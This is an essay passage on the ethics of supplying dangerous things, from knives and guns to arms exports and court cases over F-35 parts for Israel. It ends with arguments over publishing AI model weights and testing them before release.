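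The doctrine gives no formula for proportionality. With the knives, the firm has to show that giving 100,000 households the use of a good knife for its working life justifies one death. Most people seem to accept this, since there is no movement to ban kitchen knives. The firm's profit is a weak justification because the people who die get none of it. The benefit to users should also be measured against the next best product. If a knife with a rounded tip works nearly as well for cooking and is much harder to stab with, the firm has to justify the deaths by the small added convenience of a pointed tip.

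Michael Walzer added a further requirement in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought it too easy for soldiers to say that they had not intended to kill civilians. He wanted them to try to reduce the number they killed, even at some risk to themselves. In one of his examples, British soldiers in the First World War were throwing bombs into cellars that might hide Germans. They shouted down beforehand in case civilians were inside, although a German who heard them might have shot first.

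A supplier's cost is normally money. Suppose that rounding the tips would add two dollars to the price of each knife and prevent four of the ten killings. The total would be two million dollars, or half a million for each life saved. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at more than ten million dollars when it evaluates safety rules. A firm that refused to round the tips would therefore fail Walzer's test, even if selling pointed knives did more good than harm overall. If the firm did round them, the sales would be permissible under the doctrine, even though six people would still be killed.

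### The claims of lawful users

The American philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that weighing total benefits against total deaths concedes too much. In *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* (2003), he argues that owning a gun is a right, though not an absolute one. He says that owning a gun makes it easier to do wrong, but the owner still has to make a separate decision to do it, and we don't normally forbid things just because they make wrongdoing easier.

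Huemer bases the right to own a gun mostly on self-defence. He imagines a killer breaking into a house where the victim keeps a gun by the bed. As the victim reaches for the gun, an accomplice takes it away, and the killer stabs the victim to death. Huemer thinks the accomplice has done something nearly as bad as murder, and that a government that bans guns does the same to everyone who would have used one to survive an attack. Since it is wrong to murder one person even to save several, he concludes that a ban would be justified only if it saved many times as many lives as were lost because of it.

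Huemer also thought that guns saved more lives than they took. He relied partly on a 1993 survey which implied that Americans used guns in self-defence 2.5 million times a year, and that in 400,000 of those cases the person believed the gun had certainly or almost certainly saved a life. LaFollette (2000), in *Gun Control*, points to a serious weakness in the survey. Only about 1 percent of the 5,000 households reported using a gun defensively, so there were ninety-nine chances of a false yes for every chance of a false no. If just one in two hundred households that had not used a gun wrongly said they had, about half of the 2.5 million uses never happened. Huemer's reply to his critics, *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints* (2019), calls the evidence on most of these questions inconclusive and relies on the moral argument.

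In *A Challenge to Gun Rights*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan rejects the moral argument as well. He holds that the right of self-defence matters because it protects the more basic right to physical security. The accomplice disarms only the victim, whereas a ban, if it works, is more like disarming both people and then protecting the victim. McMahan's test case is prison, where inmates are in constant danger and guards are often too far away to help. Prisoners keep their right to defend themselves, but hardly anyone thinks the state violates it by denying them guns, because they are safer without them. This is a good objection to the idea that self-defence always entitles people to the best available weapon. It applies less well to a ban outside prison, where people aren't searched for weapons the way prisoners are.

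Huemer replies that a ban may make people safer on average without making each of them safer. A woman whose violent former husband is much stronger than she is, and whom the police will not guard, is worse off if neither of them can buy a gun. He says it makes no difference that the government doesn't know who these people are. Most people think a sheriff must not frame an innocent man, even to prevent a deadly riot. In Huemer's variation, the sheriff fabricates evidence against the owner of a particular number plate without knowing who that is, and this seems no better.

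In *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All*, Crummett and Swenson agree that a ban would endanger some people but think the government's ignorance does matter. They borrow an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Six people are locked in suitcases, five on a railway track and one on a footbridge above it, and nobody knows who is where. A runaway trolley will kill the five unless you push the sixth suitcase into its path. Pushing raises each person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six, so they would presumably all want you to push.

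The suitcase case seems closer to a gun law than the sheriff case does, because the sheriff also lies and corrupts a trial. But the people in the suitcases know no more than you do, whereas the woman with the violent husband knows that she is in danger. Crummett and Swenson accept that a ban should accommodate people in special circumstances as far as is feasible. A permit for people who can show that they face a serious threat would meet much of Huemer's objection, if the permit office issued it quickly.

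Huemer's argument, even if it succeeds, is about what a state may forbid. A company that stops making pistols does not take them from people who already own them, and McMahan notes that advocates of gun rights do not usually claim that the state must provide people with guns. A gun firm can use the argument as a strong reply to someone who wants to close it down, and can count the lives saved in self-defense among the benefits of selling guns. But the argument does not support a firm that keeps supplying a shop with a record of selling to criminals.

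LaFollette points out that guns, unlike cars, are designed to do harm. He rejects the slogan that guns don't kill people, writing that one could say the same of tactical nuclear weapons. He would allow lawful ownership of handguns but treat them like dynamite. The owner would owe compensation for any harm done with the gun, even by a thief and even if the owner had been careful, and could insure against the cost.

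### What American courts require

In the United States, by contrast, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most lawsuits against makers and sellers of guns over other people's criminal use of them. Exceptions include suits against a seller who supplied a gun to someone the seller knew, or should have known, was likely to misuse it, which would cover the shopkeeper with the murderous customer. Buyers can also sue over broken warranties. People can sue over defective designs, but if someone fired the gun while committing a crime, the Act treats that crime as the only legal cause of the injury, which is very close to Hart and Honoré's principle.

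Another exception lets a suit go ahead if the company knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation helped cause the harm. The Mexican government tried to use it in 2021, when it sued seven American manufacturers. Mexico has one gun shop and issues fewer than fifty gun permits a year, but its government says that up to 90 percent of the guns recovered at its crime scenes came from the United States. It argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by American dealers to traffickers who supplied the drug cartels.

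In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court, rejected Mexico's claim against gun manufacturers. The justices had "little doubt" that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But under federal law, a person aids a crime only if he takes part in it as something he wants to bring about. Merchants do not become accomplices just because they know that some customers will misuse their products.

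Kagan explained the line with two earlier cases. In *Direct Sales* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, at least 300 times what a typical doctor needed. It offered him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, even after the federal narcotics bureau had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an ISIS attack sued social media companies that knew the group's supporters were using their sites to recruit and raise money. The Court dismissed the suit because the companies had given ISIS no special help and had treated it like their billion other users.

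The justices thought the gun manufacturers were much more like Twitter than like the pharmacy. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico had not named the crooked dealers or shown that the manufacturers knew who they were. Mexico also complained that the companies had not banned bulk sales or monitored their dealers. The Court treated this as a failure to act, which rarely makes anyone an accomplice. Finally, Mexico objected to products that cartels particularly liked, including a Colt pistol engraved with the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. The Court answered that such guns might also appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans.

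Mexico lost partly because it could not show that the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law. But Kagan added that it was "far from clear" that selling to known rogue dealers on ordinary terms would be enough to make them liable. This is hard to accept morally. A manufacturer that knows a particular shop is arming a cartel and still fills its next order is in much the same position as the man with the knives. Dutch judges convicted Frans van Anraat even though they assumed he wanted only money.

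The Court accepted that manufacturers' failures to act may be blameworthy in some sense, and that responsible manufacturers might well restrict their dealers. States have some room to demand more, because the exception Mexico relied on covers violations of state laws. New York passed a law in 2021 requiring gun companies to use reasonable controls, and a federal appeals court upheld it in July 2025, a month after the Court decided the Mexican case. Justice Clarence Thomas would perhaps leave states less room, since he suggested in a separate opinion that a company might have to be found guilty or liable for a violation before anyone could sue it under the exception.

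### Responsibility and control over AI models

A developer that publishes a model's weights resembles the companies in both recent cases because it offers the same thing to everyone and knows that some users are criminals. Under the Court's reasoning, this would probably not make the developer their accomplice. But the 2005 Act protects only the gun and ammunition business, so a developer sued for ordinary negligence could not rely on it.

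The moral argument for such developers often starts from control. In the 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, the founder of Drupal, a free program for running websites, argues that people should answer for the choices they control. Model developers control training, testing and release. The businesses that build products on a model decide which data and tools it can reach and whether a person must approve its actions. Users decide whether to misuse it deliberately. The owner of a fraudulent website that runs on Drupal is to blame for the fraud, though the Drupal project must still deal properly with security flaws in its own code.

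This view works well for accidents. If a company lets an AI agent delete customer records without asking anyone, the company is at fault because it could have added an approval step. The view works less well for deliberate killing. A man who downloads a model to help him plan a murder builds the system, sets its permissions and uses it himself, so he will not add a step to protect his victim. The only others with any control were the developer and the site that hosted the file, and they had it before he began.

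The essay on dri.es accepts that, for a sufficiently dangerous model, release could be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control. It would still let governments block a release only if there were clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By July 2026 its author had seen no public evidence of such a model but thought one would eventually appear. Catastrophic harm here means mass deaths or something comparable, so governments could not block a model for helping ten people a year commit separate murders.

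A developer that publishes its model's weights answers for the decision to publish, including whatever it could foresee at the time about losing control afterwards. In the same way, a host who hands his car keys to a drunk guest answers for handing them over, even though he can't control the steering. Taken crudely, the principle would wrongly reward developers for giving control away. A company that kept its model closed would answer for failing to refuse the murderer's request, while one that published the same model could say that it had no way to intervene.

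Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *When AI Moves Downstream*, go further, arguing that an open-source developer's lack of control over later users increases its responsibility. In judging software developers, they also consider other features, such as how risky the software is and whether its purpose is general or special. The author of a compiler, which turns programmers' code into something a computer can run, has little responsibility for what other people write. AI is also general-purpose, which reduces the developer's responsibility, but they think its riskiness and the developer's choice of training data increase it.

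They say little about why less control should mean more responsibility. It is hard to believe that a developer is more to blame for a murder because it could not have stopped it. The claim makes better sense if it is about care before release. Walzer's demand to reduce the harm still applies to a developer that will be unable to close anyone's account, so that developer has to take all its precautions beforehand.

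## The view that the recipient and the cause decide

Many people find both of these views too sweeping. They approve of sending artillery to a country that is fighting off an invasion and condemn sending the same guns to a government that shells its own towns, although the supplier knows in both cases that people will die. On this third view, the ethics of supplying weapons depends on who will receive them and what they will use them for. Supplying them is permissible if the recipient will probably use them justly, and it may be a duty if people would otherwise be massacred.

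### The right to security

Christensen (2015), in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, defends this view for sales between states. He begins with the undisputed right not to be killed, tortured, raped or assaulted. States have a duty to protect their citizens from such attacks, and they need weapons to do it. Some states can't make good enough weapons, so a ban on all arms sales would leave their people exposed. Other states could make their own but may reasonably buy from a country that makes them more efficiently. Worldwide disarmament would protect people too, but no state can bring it about, and a state that disarmed would be defenceless against any neighbour that had secretly kept its weapons.

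The same right also limits the trade. It rules out selling some weapons to anyone, such as nerve gas, which drifts far beyond the battlefield, and landmines, which keep killing long after the war. It also rules out some buyers. Christensen argues that a state that arms a regime which kills its own citizens or attacks its neighbours becomes complicit in those crimes. He thinks governments must refuse to make such sales and must stop their arms companies from making them.

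On this view, supplying a weapon can't be wrong simply because the weapon will kill. Killing a soldier who is shelling a town may be justified as defence, and so may arming the people who kill him. Just-war theorists say that such a soldier is *liable* to attack, meaning that by his actions he has lost his usual right not to be attacked. It is wrong to help harm people who are not liable, and supplying non-lethal equipment can do that too. Christensen quotes a US State Department report on Uzbekistan that records accusations that the security forces suffocated human rights activists with gas masks. Supplying gas masks to those forces might be harder to defend than supplying anti-tank missiles to a country under invasion, although the missiles would kill far more people.

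### Arming a tyrant to protect your own citizens

Governments often say they arm brutal regimes to keep their own citizens safe. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States sharply increased arms sales to countries helping it fight terrorism. One was Uzbekistan, where the State Department described torture as systematic.

Christensen doubts that such sales make the supplier's citizens safer. Arming a regime that a terrorist group hates may bring the group more recruits and make it more hostile to the supplier. Even if a sale makes the supplier's citizens slightly safer, they may have no right to the extra safety. He imagines a wealthy mother in a quiet neighbourhood who locks her doors and has an alarm. A guard patrolling outside would make her child a little safer, but she doesn't owe the child a guard. And if citizens are owed more protection, their government must show that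 it had no other acceptable way to provide it.

His last reply is the most important, because it applies even if the government wins all the other arguments. He says that a government's duty is to protect its citizens by permissible means, and that helping torturers does not become permissible just because nothing else would work. A driver may go faster than usual to get a dying passenger to hospital, but a parent may not kill a stranger to get a heart for a dying child, although one life is at stake on each side.

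The heart case differs somewhat from an arms sale, because the parent kills the stranger personally and needs his body, whereas the exporter doesn't carry out the torture or need it to happen. Somebody who thinks enabling harm is easier to justify than doing it could therefore accept a sale that prevented a much larger attack. But they would need real evidence of that attack, and the torture in Uzbekistan was already happening, unlike the small risk that a careful driver will hit someone.

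Christensen also dismisses the hope that weapons will buy influence over how a regime treats its people, since a supplier can offer other favours that don't make repression easier. (He rejects the argument that such regimes would only buy elsewhere, too, but that is a separate problem.)

### Tyrants with real enemies

A better argument for arming such regimes appeals to the safety of the people living under them. In *Arming the Outlaws* (2019), Christensen considers "outlaw states", which oppress their citizens or attack their neighbours. He accepts that these states can have legitimate security interests, because weapons can also keep out an attacker who would endanger their citizens.

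The Soviet Union in 1941 is an example. Stalin's government had killed enormous numbers of its own people, but Germany was invading and planned to starve millions more. Britain and the United States sent the Soviets thousands of tanks and aircraft, and few people now think they should have refused.

Few outlaw states face anything like that invasion. When a threat is real, a supplier can often deal with it in ways that add less to the regime's power over its citizens, such as stationing its own air-defence crews in the country or pressuring the likely attacker. If it must send weapons, it can at least choose ones that are little use against a crowd, such as anti-aircraft missiles rather than armoured cars.

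Weapons also remain after the threat has passed. In February 1944, with the Germans in retreat, Soviet security troops deported nearly half a million Chechens and Ingush in lorries the United States had sent to help defeat Hitler, and many thousands died. Weapons may also end up with groups the supplier has never dealt with. *The Ethics of Arming Rebels* (Pattison, 2015) cites research showing that stealing from government stockpiles is one of the main ways rebels arm themselves. A supplier that justifies arming an outlaw state by its need for defence has to weigh this later harm against the danger from the attacker. The balance clearly favoured supply in 1941, but it rarely will when the danger is a border dispute or a rival's new jets.

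### Arming rebels

Pattison thinks it is generally wrong to arm rebels, even against a very bad regime, though he allows rare exceptions. Suppliers often know little about who the rebels are, whether they will spare civilians, or how they would govern. A state can train its own soldiers in the laws of war and court-martial those who break them, but it can do little to rebels except stop supplying them.

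Arming rebels may also lead someone else to arm the government. Pattison cites a study of 114 civil wars between 1946 and 2002, which found that whenever a rebel group received major conventional weapons, the government also received arms from another source. Such supplies made wars bloodier and no shorter. This may be partly because outsiders send heavy weapons to wars that are already going badly, but the findings give little reason to hope that a shipment will end a war quickly.

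Those who hold the user alone responsible would say that the British government, for example, isn't responsible for weapons that China sends in response. Pattison disagrees because he thinks other people's choices reduce the weight of the harm somewhat but do not remove it, so they can change the verdict only in close cases.

Finally, weapons spread to people they weren't meant for. In 2014, Islamic State fighters reportedly picked up American weapons dropped for the Kurds fighting them. Christensen adds that a state can withdraw its troops or jets if the rebels it is helping start killing civilians, but it can't take back rifles. Rebels are quite likely to start doing this, because a regime that punishes people for joining a rebellion gives the rebels a reason to punish people for staying out.

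The exceptions arise when the risks are unusually low or the alternative is unusually terrible. Pattison suggests that arming the Bosnian Muslims in the 1990s and the fighters against apartheid in South Africa may have qualified. He also thinks it can occasionally be right to arm rebels whose war is unjust, for instance to let them protect a refugee camp or to produce a stalemate in which both sides negotiate. So the justice of the recipient's war does not settle whether a supplier may support it, since more weapons can also make a just war worse.

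The philosopher Helen Frowe reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, which she and Matheson summarise in *A Symposium on The Ethics of Indirect Intervention*. Even a justified rebellion usually kills some innocent people, and those who assist it enable their deaths. Frowe argues that a government may not assist a rebellion if, at similar cost, it could have prevented more harm without enabling comparable wrongs, for example by paying for disease prevention. Foreign backers may therefore be wrong to help rebels who are right to fight. This would condemn a great deal of military aid, since vaccines and bed nets save lives very cheaply. A defender of such aid would have to say that a people's freedom has value beyond the lives it saves. In the same symposium, Christopher Finlay points out how hard it is to weigh a democratic future against the lives that may be lost fighting for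 it.

### Just-war criteria for a shipment

The traditional criteria for going to war can serve as a checklist for arms exports. Rob Arnett, a US Air Force officer, adapted six of them in *Ethics and Arms Sales*, published in The Strategy Bridge.

- **Competent authority:** the government has substantial public support, controls its territory and looks after its citizens adequately.
- **Just cause:** it has a legitimate reason to want the weapons and a record of using force only for such reasons.
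- **Right intention:** it is likely to use force to bring about a stable peace.
- **Reasonable chance of success:** it can probably achieve its aims.
- **Last resort:** without military force, its chance of achieving them would be unacceptably low.
- **Proportionality:** it is likely to use no more force than the situation calls for.

Arnett tells officials to assume that the buyer will use the weapons eventually and won't ask permission. He applies the test to Nigeria, which wanted American attack helicopters in 2014 to fight the Islamist group Boko Haram. Nigeria had a good reason to fight, but its security services were killing and torturing people with impunity, so he thinks Nigeria failed the requirement of competent authority. The US government refused the sale, partly for that reason and partly because it doubted that Nigeria could keep the helicopters flying.

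He is much less strict about Saudi Arabia. He admits that selling $30 billion worth of F-15s to an authoritarian monarchy in 2011 seemed at odds with American goals on democracy and human rights, but he treats the sale as necessary flexibility, and he wants officials to apply the criteria "whenever politically possible". That exception is too generous, because the customers who fail the criteria are often the ones a government most wants to please. In 2015 Saudi Arabia began bombing Yemen with aircraft that included F-15s, and the campaign killed thousands of civilians.

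Arnett applies all six questions to the recipient. Pattison also applies some of them to the supplier. The supplier needs a just cause (when arming rebels, this means mass violations of human rights), must expect the shipment to do more good than harm, and should first have tried less violent options. He also thinks the supplier should mainly want to protect people rather than make money. Motives help predict what a supplier will do next, even if the people who escape a massacre may not care much about them. A supplier that wants money has a reason to keep shipping weapons after the rebels turn on civilians.

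### Arms for Ukraine

Ukraine's war against the Russian invasion of February 2022 passes several of these tests easily. Ukraine was defending its own territory, and 141 states voted at the United Nations to deplore Russia's aggression, with five against. Its elected government asked for the weapons. Sanctions and diplomacy had not stopped the invasion, and the main military alternative for Ukraine's friends was to fight Russia themselves, which would have been far more dangerous.

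Whether Ukraine had a reasonable chance of success depends on the aim. In 2022 it kept its capital and its independence and retook large areas in the east and south. Its 2023 offensive failed to break through. A supplier could reasonably have thought Ukraine was likely to survive as a state but unlikely to recover everything it had lost.

A weapon can fail the criteria even when the cause meets them. In July 2023 the United States agreed to send Ukraine cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Some fail to explode and can kill a farmer or a child years later, and more than a hundred countries have agreed to ban them. Christensen's objection to landmines applies to them too. Ukraine could answer that it was firing them on its own land, and that it had promised to record where they fell and clear them afterwards. This makes them easier to defend than cluster bombs dropped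 on another country, but the unexploded ones could still kill civilians.

Some also worried that weapons sent to Ukraine would be diverted. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that officials had not properly inventoried more than a billion dollars' worth of the most sensitive ones. The report did not examine whether any had been diverted.

The most serious objection concerns proportionality. Without foreign weapons, the war in Ukraine might have ended much sooner. Instead it went on for years, killed and wounded hundreds of thousands of people, many of them conscripts, and carried some risk of nuclear war. Critics say that suppliers paid for a long war that could not restore Ukraine's borders, while Ukrainians died fighting it.

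However, ending the fighting early would not have ended the harm. Russian troops had murdered civilians in Bucha and other occupied towns, and defeat would have put many more towns under occupation. Most of the people at risk also wanted to fight, at least at first. In 2022, 73 percent of Ukrainians told Gallup that their country should fight until it won. By mid-2025 only 24 percent still thought so, and 69 percent wanted a negotiated end as soon as possible. This shift made the argument from consent much weaker, though many people who want negotiations would still rather negotiate with a well-armed army behind them.

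The nuclear risk is harder to answer, because it fell on people all over the world who had no say. Ignoring it because only Russia could choose to use the bomb would be reckless, but always giving way to it would let any nuclear power stop others from arming its victims just by making a threat. The suppliers took a middle course, sending short-range weapons first, holding back long-range ones for months or years, and watching how Russia reacted. That was probably the right way to handle a risk nobody could measure, but some Ukrainians certainly died because weapons came late.

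### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, turns much of this view into law for the states that have joined it. The English Court of Appeal sets out the relevant parts in *Al-Haq, R (on the application of) v Secretary Of State* (2025). Article 6 forbids a state to authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes. This is close to the standard under which Frans van Anraat was convicted. It catches few governments, because a government that has read reports of bombed apartment blocks can usually say that it knew of a danger but not what these particular missiles would do.

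Article 7 covers cases where the supplier knows only that there is a risk. The exporting state must assess whether the weapons could be used for serious violations of human rights law or of international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and prisoners in war. It must also consider whether the export would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. The state must then consider whether it could reduce the risk, for instance by getting assurances from the buyer. If an "overriding risk" remains, it must refuse the export.

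The treaty doesn't define "overriding". New Zealand has declared that it will refuse an export if there is a substantial risk of one of the listed harms, and Switzerland has declared that it will refuse if the harm is more likely than not. But the word can also mean that a large enough security benefit may outweigh even a serious risk of war crimes. Christensen and the governments he criticises have much the same disagreement.

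Many European exporters apply a stricter-sounding rule. Under British guidance, the government will refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the items might be used for a serious violation of humanitarian law. The European Union's common rules on arms exports contain a similar test.

### F-35 parts for Israel

Courts in Britain and the Netherlands have had to decide what such rules require when the buyer is an ally. Both cases concerned the F-35, a fighter jet that eight partner countries build together. Israel buys and uses the jet.

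In September 2024 the British government concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law in Gaza. It found a clear risk of misuse and suspended about 30 of some 350 export licences. But it exempted parts that go into the F-35 programme's global pool of spares, which Israel can use. The defence secretary had advised that cutting Israel off would disrupt every partner's aircraft and undermine American confidence in Britain and NATO. The Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq asked the courts to overturn the exemption.

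The High Court rejected Al-Haq's challenge in June 2025. It thought that the treaties Al-Haq relied on were a matter for ministers, because Parliament had not made them part of domestic law, and that the government had a rational case for the exemption. Arab News' *Palestinian NGO cannot appeal UK court ruling over F-35 parts to Israel* quotes the judges as saying that the minister faced a "blunt choice" between the exemption and leaving the F-35 programme.

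In November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, mainly on a narrower ground. The guidance allows ministers to announce special measures in particular cases, and because the minister had chosen to act outside the guidance, he could not have misapplied it. GLAN, which supported the case, stresses in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* that the court never found the exemption compatible with humanitarian law, and calls the result an accountability gap. That criticism is fair, because a rule against supplying likely war criminals is much weaker if a minister can set it aside for the most valuable exports.

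The Dutch courts were stricter about the reasons a government could give. The Netherlands licensed exports of F-35 parts to several countries in 2016. After the Hamas attack of October 2023 and Israel's response in Gaza, the trade minister reviewed the licence and let deliveries to Israel continue. Oxfam Novib and other groups sued. They lost at first, but in February 2024 an appeal court in The Hague found a clear risk of serious violations and ordered the deliveries to stop.

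In October 2025 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) held that assessing the risk was the minister's job, not the appeal judges'. But he had used the wrong test, so the court gave him six weeks to reassess the risk. If he found a clear risk, he could no longer allow the exports. In the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), the cabinet accepted that the test could not include wider foreign-policy interests, the kind of interests on which the British exemption was based.

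The Dutch judgment also has a weakness. *De Hoge Raad over de F-35-uitvoer naar Israël* notes that the court found nothing in the Arms Trade Treaty or the European rules that obliges a state to reassess a licence when circumstances change. The treaty only encourages reassessment. The minister lost because he had reassessed the licence using the wrong test, and he might have been safer if he had never reassessed it. The judgment could therefore reward the same deliberate ignorance shown by a pistol firm that never asks where the police recover its guns.

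The new review kept Israel excluded from the licence. The cabinet told the lower house of parliament that a ceasefire had changed the situation, but that one month was too short to judge whether it would last (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The cabinet promised another review within six months.

The British case has ended, but the exemption is still a political issue. *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel* (Eichner, 2026) reports that by late September 2026 Britain had suspended or refused more than 80 licences and added a second test, based on its view that Israel's presence in the Palestinian territories is unlawful. Parts for the F-35 pool remained largely exempt. Common Dreams' *UK's New Israel Sanctions Haven't Actually Suspended Any Weapons Transfers* reports that, eight days after the new test began, the trade department admitted the test had led to no further suspensions.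 The department said this was largely because it had already suspended the relevant licences.

Outsiders find it hard to check such assurances. *Secret UK Arms Files Reveal Wartime Exports and Unanswered Questions* (2026) describes licensing records that Channel 4 News obtained that autumn. Ministers had classed 33 licences as covering training aircraft, but only 16 of those in the records mentioned training aircraft alone. The government says the records give only a partial picture of its assessments.

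### Suppliers that cannot choose

Eichner reports that Emily Thornberry, who chairs the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, has suggested that Britain follow the Dutch and mark its parts as not for Israeli aircraft. The Dutch had by then excluded Israel without leaving the programme, although their cabinet worried about looking unreliable. If marking the parts worked, it would be the sort of alternative that Christensen thinks a government must rule out before it invokes national security.

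But the Netherlands has more control than Britain over where the parts go. Castanet's *Dutch high court orders government to reevaluate license* explains that the Netherlands houses one of three regional warehouses for F-35 parts, so it can stop a shipment to Israel. Britain makes parts for a common stock, and the High Court accepted that Britain had no power to tell the other partners where to send them. Britain can still decide whether to contribute to the stock, and it knows which countries draw on it.

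A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose who downloads them, whether that is an army defending a border, the army invading across it or someone planning a murder. Arnett wants every recipient to pass all six tests before a sale. Applied to publication, this requirement would forbid releasing anything that gave serious help with killing, because some of the people who download it are bound to fail. The developer could instead ask whether the good uses outweigh the bad ones across everyone who might download the model, but that is the proportionality test from double effect, which does not depend on who a particular recipient is or why they are fighting.

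## Positions on releasing AI model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose who receives them, but it can decide whether to publish, what to test beforehand and what to leave out of the model. Americans argued loudly and publicly about these choices in July 2026, shortly after Moonshot released Kimi K3. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes Kimi K3 as the first Chinese model to rank first on a major coding leaderboard, ahead of the leading American models. Moonshot promised to publish the weights within two weeks, and some American officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open models.

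### Openness as the default

More than 200 companies and organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, datasets and tools. Their example is open-source software, which began as a challenge to companies that kept their code secret and now runs most of the internet.

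Several arguments for releasing model weights are economic. A school or a small company can build on an advanced open model without training its own or paying top prices for every task. When many firms can adapt and host the same model, they also compete over cloud services and applications, which lowers prices. A customer that runs a model on its own machines keeps control of its data and does not depend on one provider.

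The point about dependence had become more persuasive six weeks earlier, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Fable came back on 1 July. The shutdown would not have affected a company running an open model on its own servers.

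The signatories also think openness makes people safer. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, as Hugging Face did when the closed models refused to help it. Outside researchers can examine an open model and find its weaknesses. Closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and a society that relies on a few of them is vulnerable if those few fail.

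The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still reject prohibition and want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If "demonstrated" means that somebody has already been hurt, the evidence will come too late to withdraw the model. The signatories are much closer to those who want testing before release than the tone of their letter suggests if a laboratory test is enough. They describe the benefits at length but never mention biological weapons or deaths, so the letter omits the lethal harms that the proportionality test from double effect weighs against those benefits.

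The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, defends open weights although he believes AI may soon be very dangerous. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, while staff are testing a new model. He also argues that a closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one employee with the wrong motives could leak it. He says open models come out after testing, and after similar models have been available as a service for some time.

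He worries most that a few chief executives are making decisions for all of humanity, though nobody chose them to and they lack the background. He wants an international safety organisation, recognised by governments, to judge whether models are safe. He adds that if AI is slowed down, people will also die of illnesses that faster research might have cured.

The possibility of a leak is a weak reason to publish a model, since publishing makes its spread certain, but it is a good reason for laboratories to improve their security. The worry about chief executives does not settle the matter in favour of openness either, because an international body might well decide that some weights should stay private. antirez allows for a similar restriction, saying that once models become dangerous in fields such as biology, developers can train the open ones without certain branches of science.

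### Testing before release

Sanfilippo was replying to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which had not signed the letter. In a statement Anthropic published a few days after the letter, Amodei says that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thinks that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little good, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to attempt a biological attack.

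He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Testers would check whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological attacks, and look for signs that it might behave in ways its developers did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks testing must be global to work, and hopes China would agree to it because a biological attack would threaten China as well.

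Amodei accepts much of what the signatories say about access, competition and control. He doubts their claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he argues that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did when the US government rushed to produce COVID vaccines.

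This is a strong reply to anyone who generalises from computer security. A defender who finds a flaw in a program can send out a fix within days, whereas protecting people from a new virus requires trials, factories and several billion doses. But tests before release would only partly settle the disagreement, although Amodei hopes they will settle it. Testers can find out what a model helps an attacker do, but how much it will help defenders depends on hospitals, laboratories and health ministries that have not used it yet.

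He also leaves unclear what should happen to an open model that fails testing. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, says that testing has no force unless governments ban the models that fail. He compares the objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He replies that governments have banned guns anyway and made people safer. He adds that governments could enforce a ban against Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, and that this would drive a banned model onto the dark web.

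MacCarthy's ban would certainly deter ordinary companies, but they were never the danger, and a terrorist needs only one copy of the model. The ban would work much better if it applied before publication. After publication, it would mainly hinder people who want to run the largest models, because those need a data centre.

Some critics call testing pointless because safeguards are so easy to remove that a criminal will not be using the model that passed the test. Testers can deal with this by removing the safeguards themselves. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI did so in 2025 with its open model gpt-oss. The company delayed the release, trained the model to carry out malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available.

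Özcan and her co-authors think this is sensible but limited. They object that OpenAI judged its own model by its own standard, with no outside check, and that comparing each release with existing models means the standard changes as new models come out. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

### Four levels of access

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that a model should be only as open as its developer can show to be safe. They describe four levels of access.

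- **Open download:** anyone can have the weights. They expect this to remain appropriate for most models.
- **Verified download:** only researchers with checked credentials can have the weights. This is for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already vet researchers in a similar way.
- **Sandbox:** researchers can experiment with the model in a controlled environment but never receive the weights.
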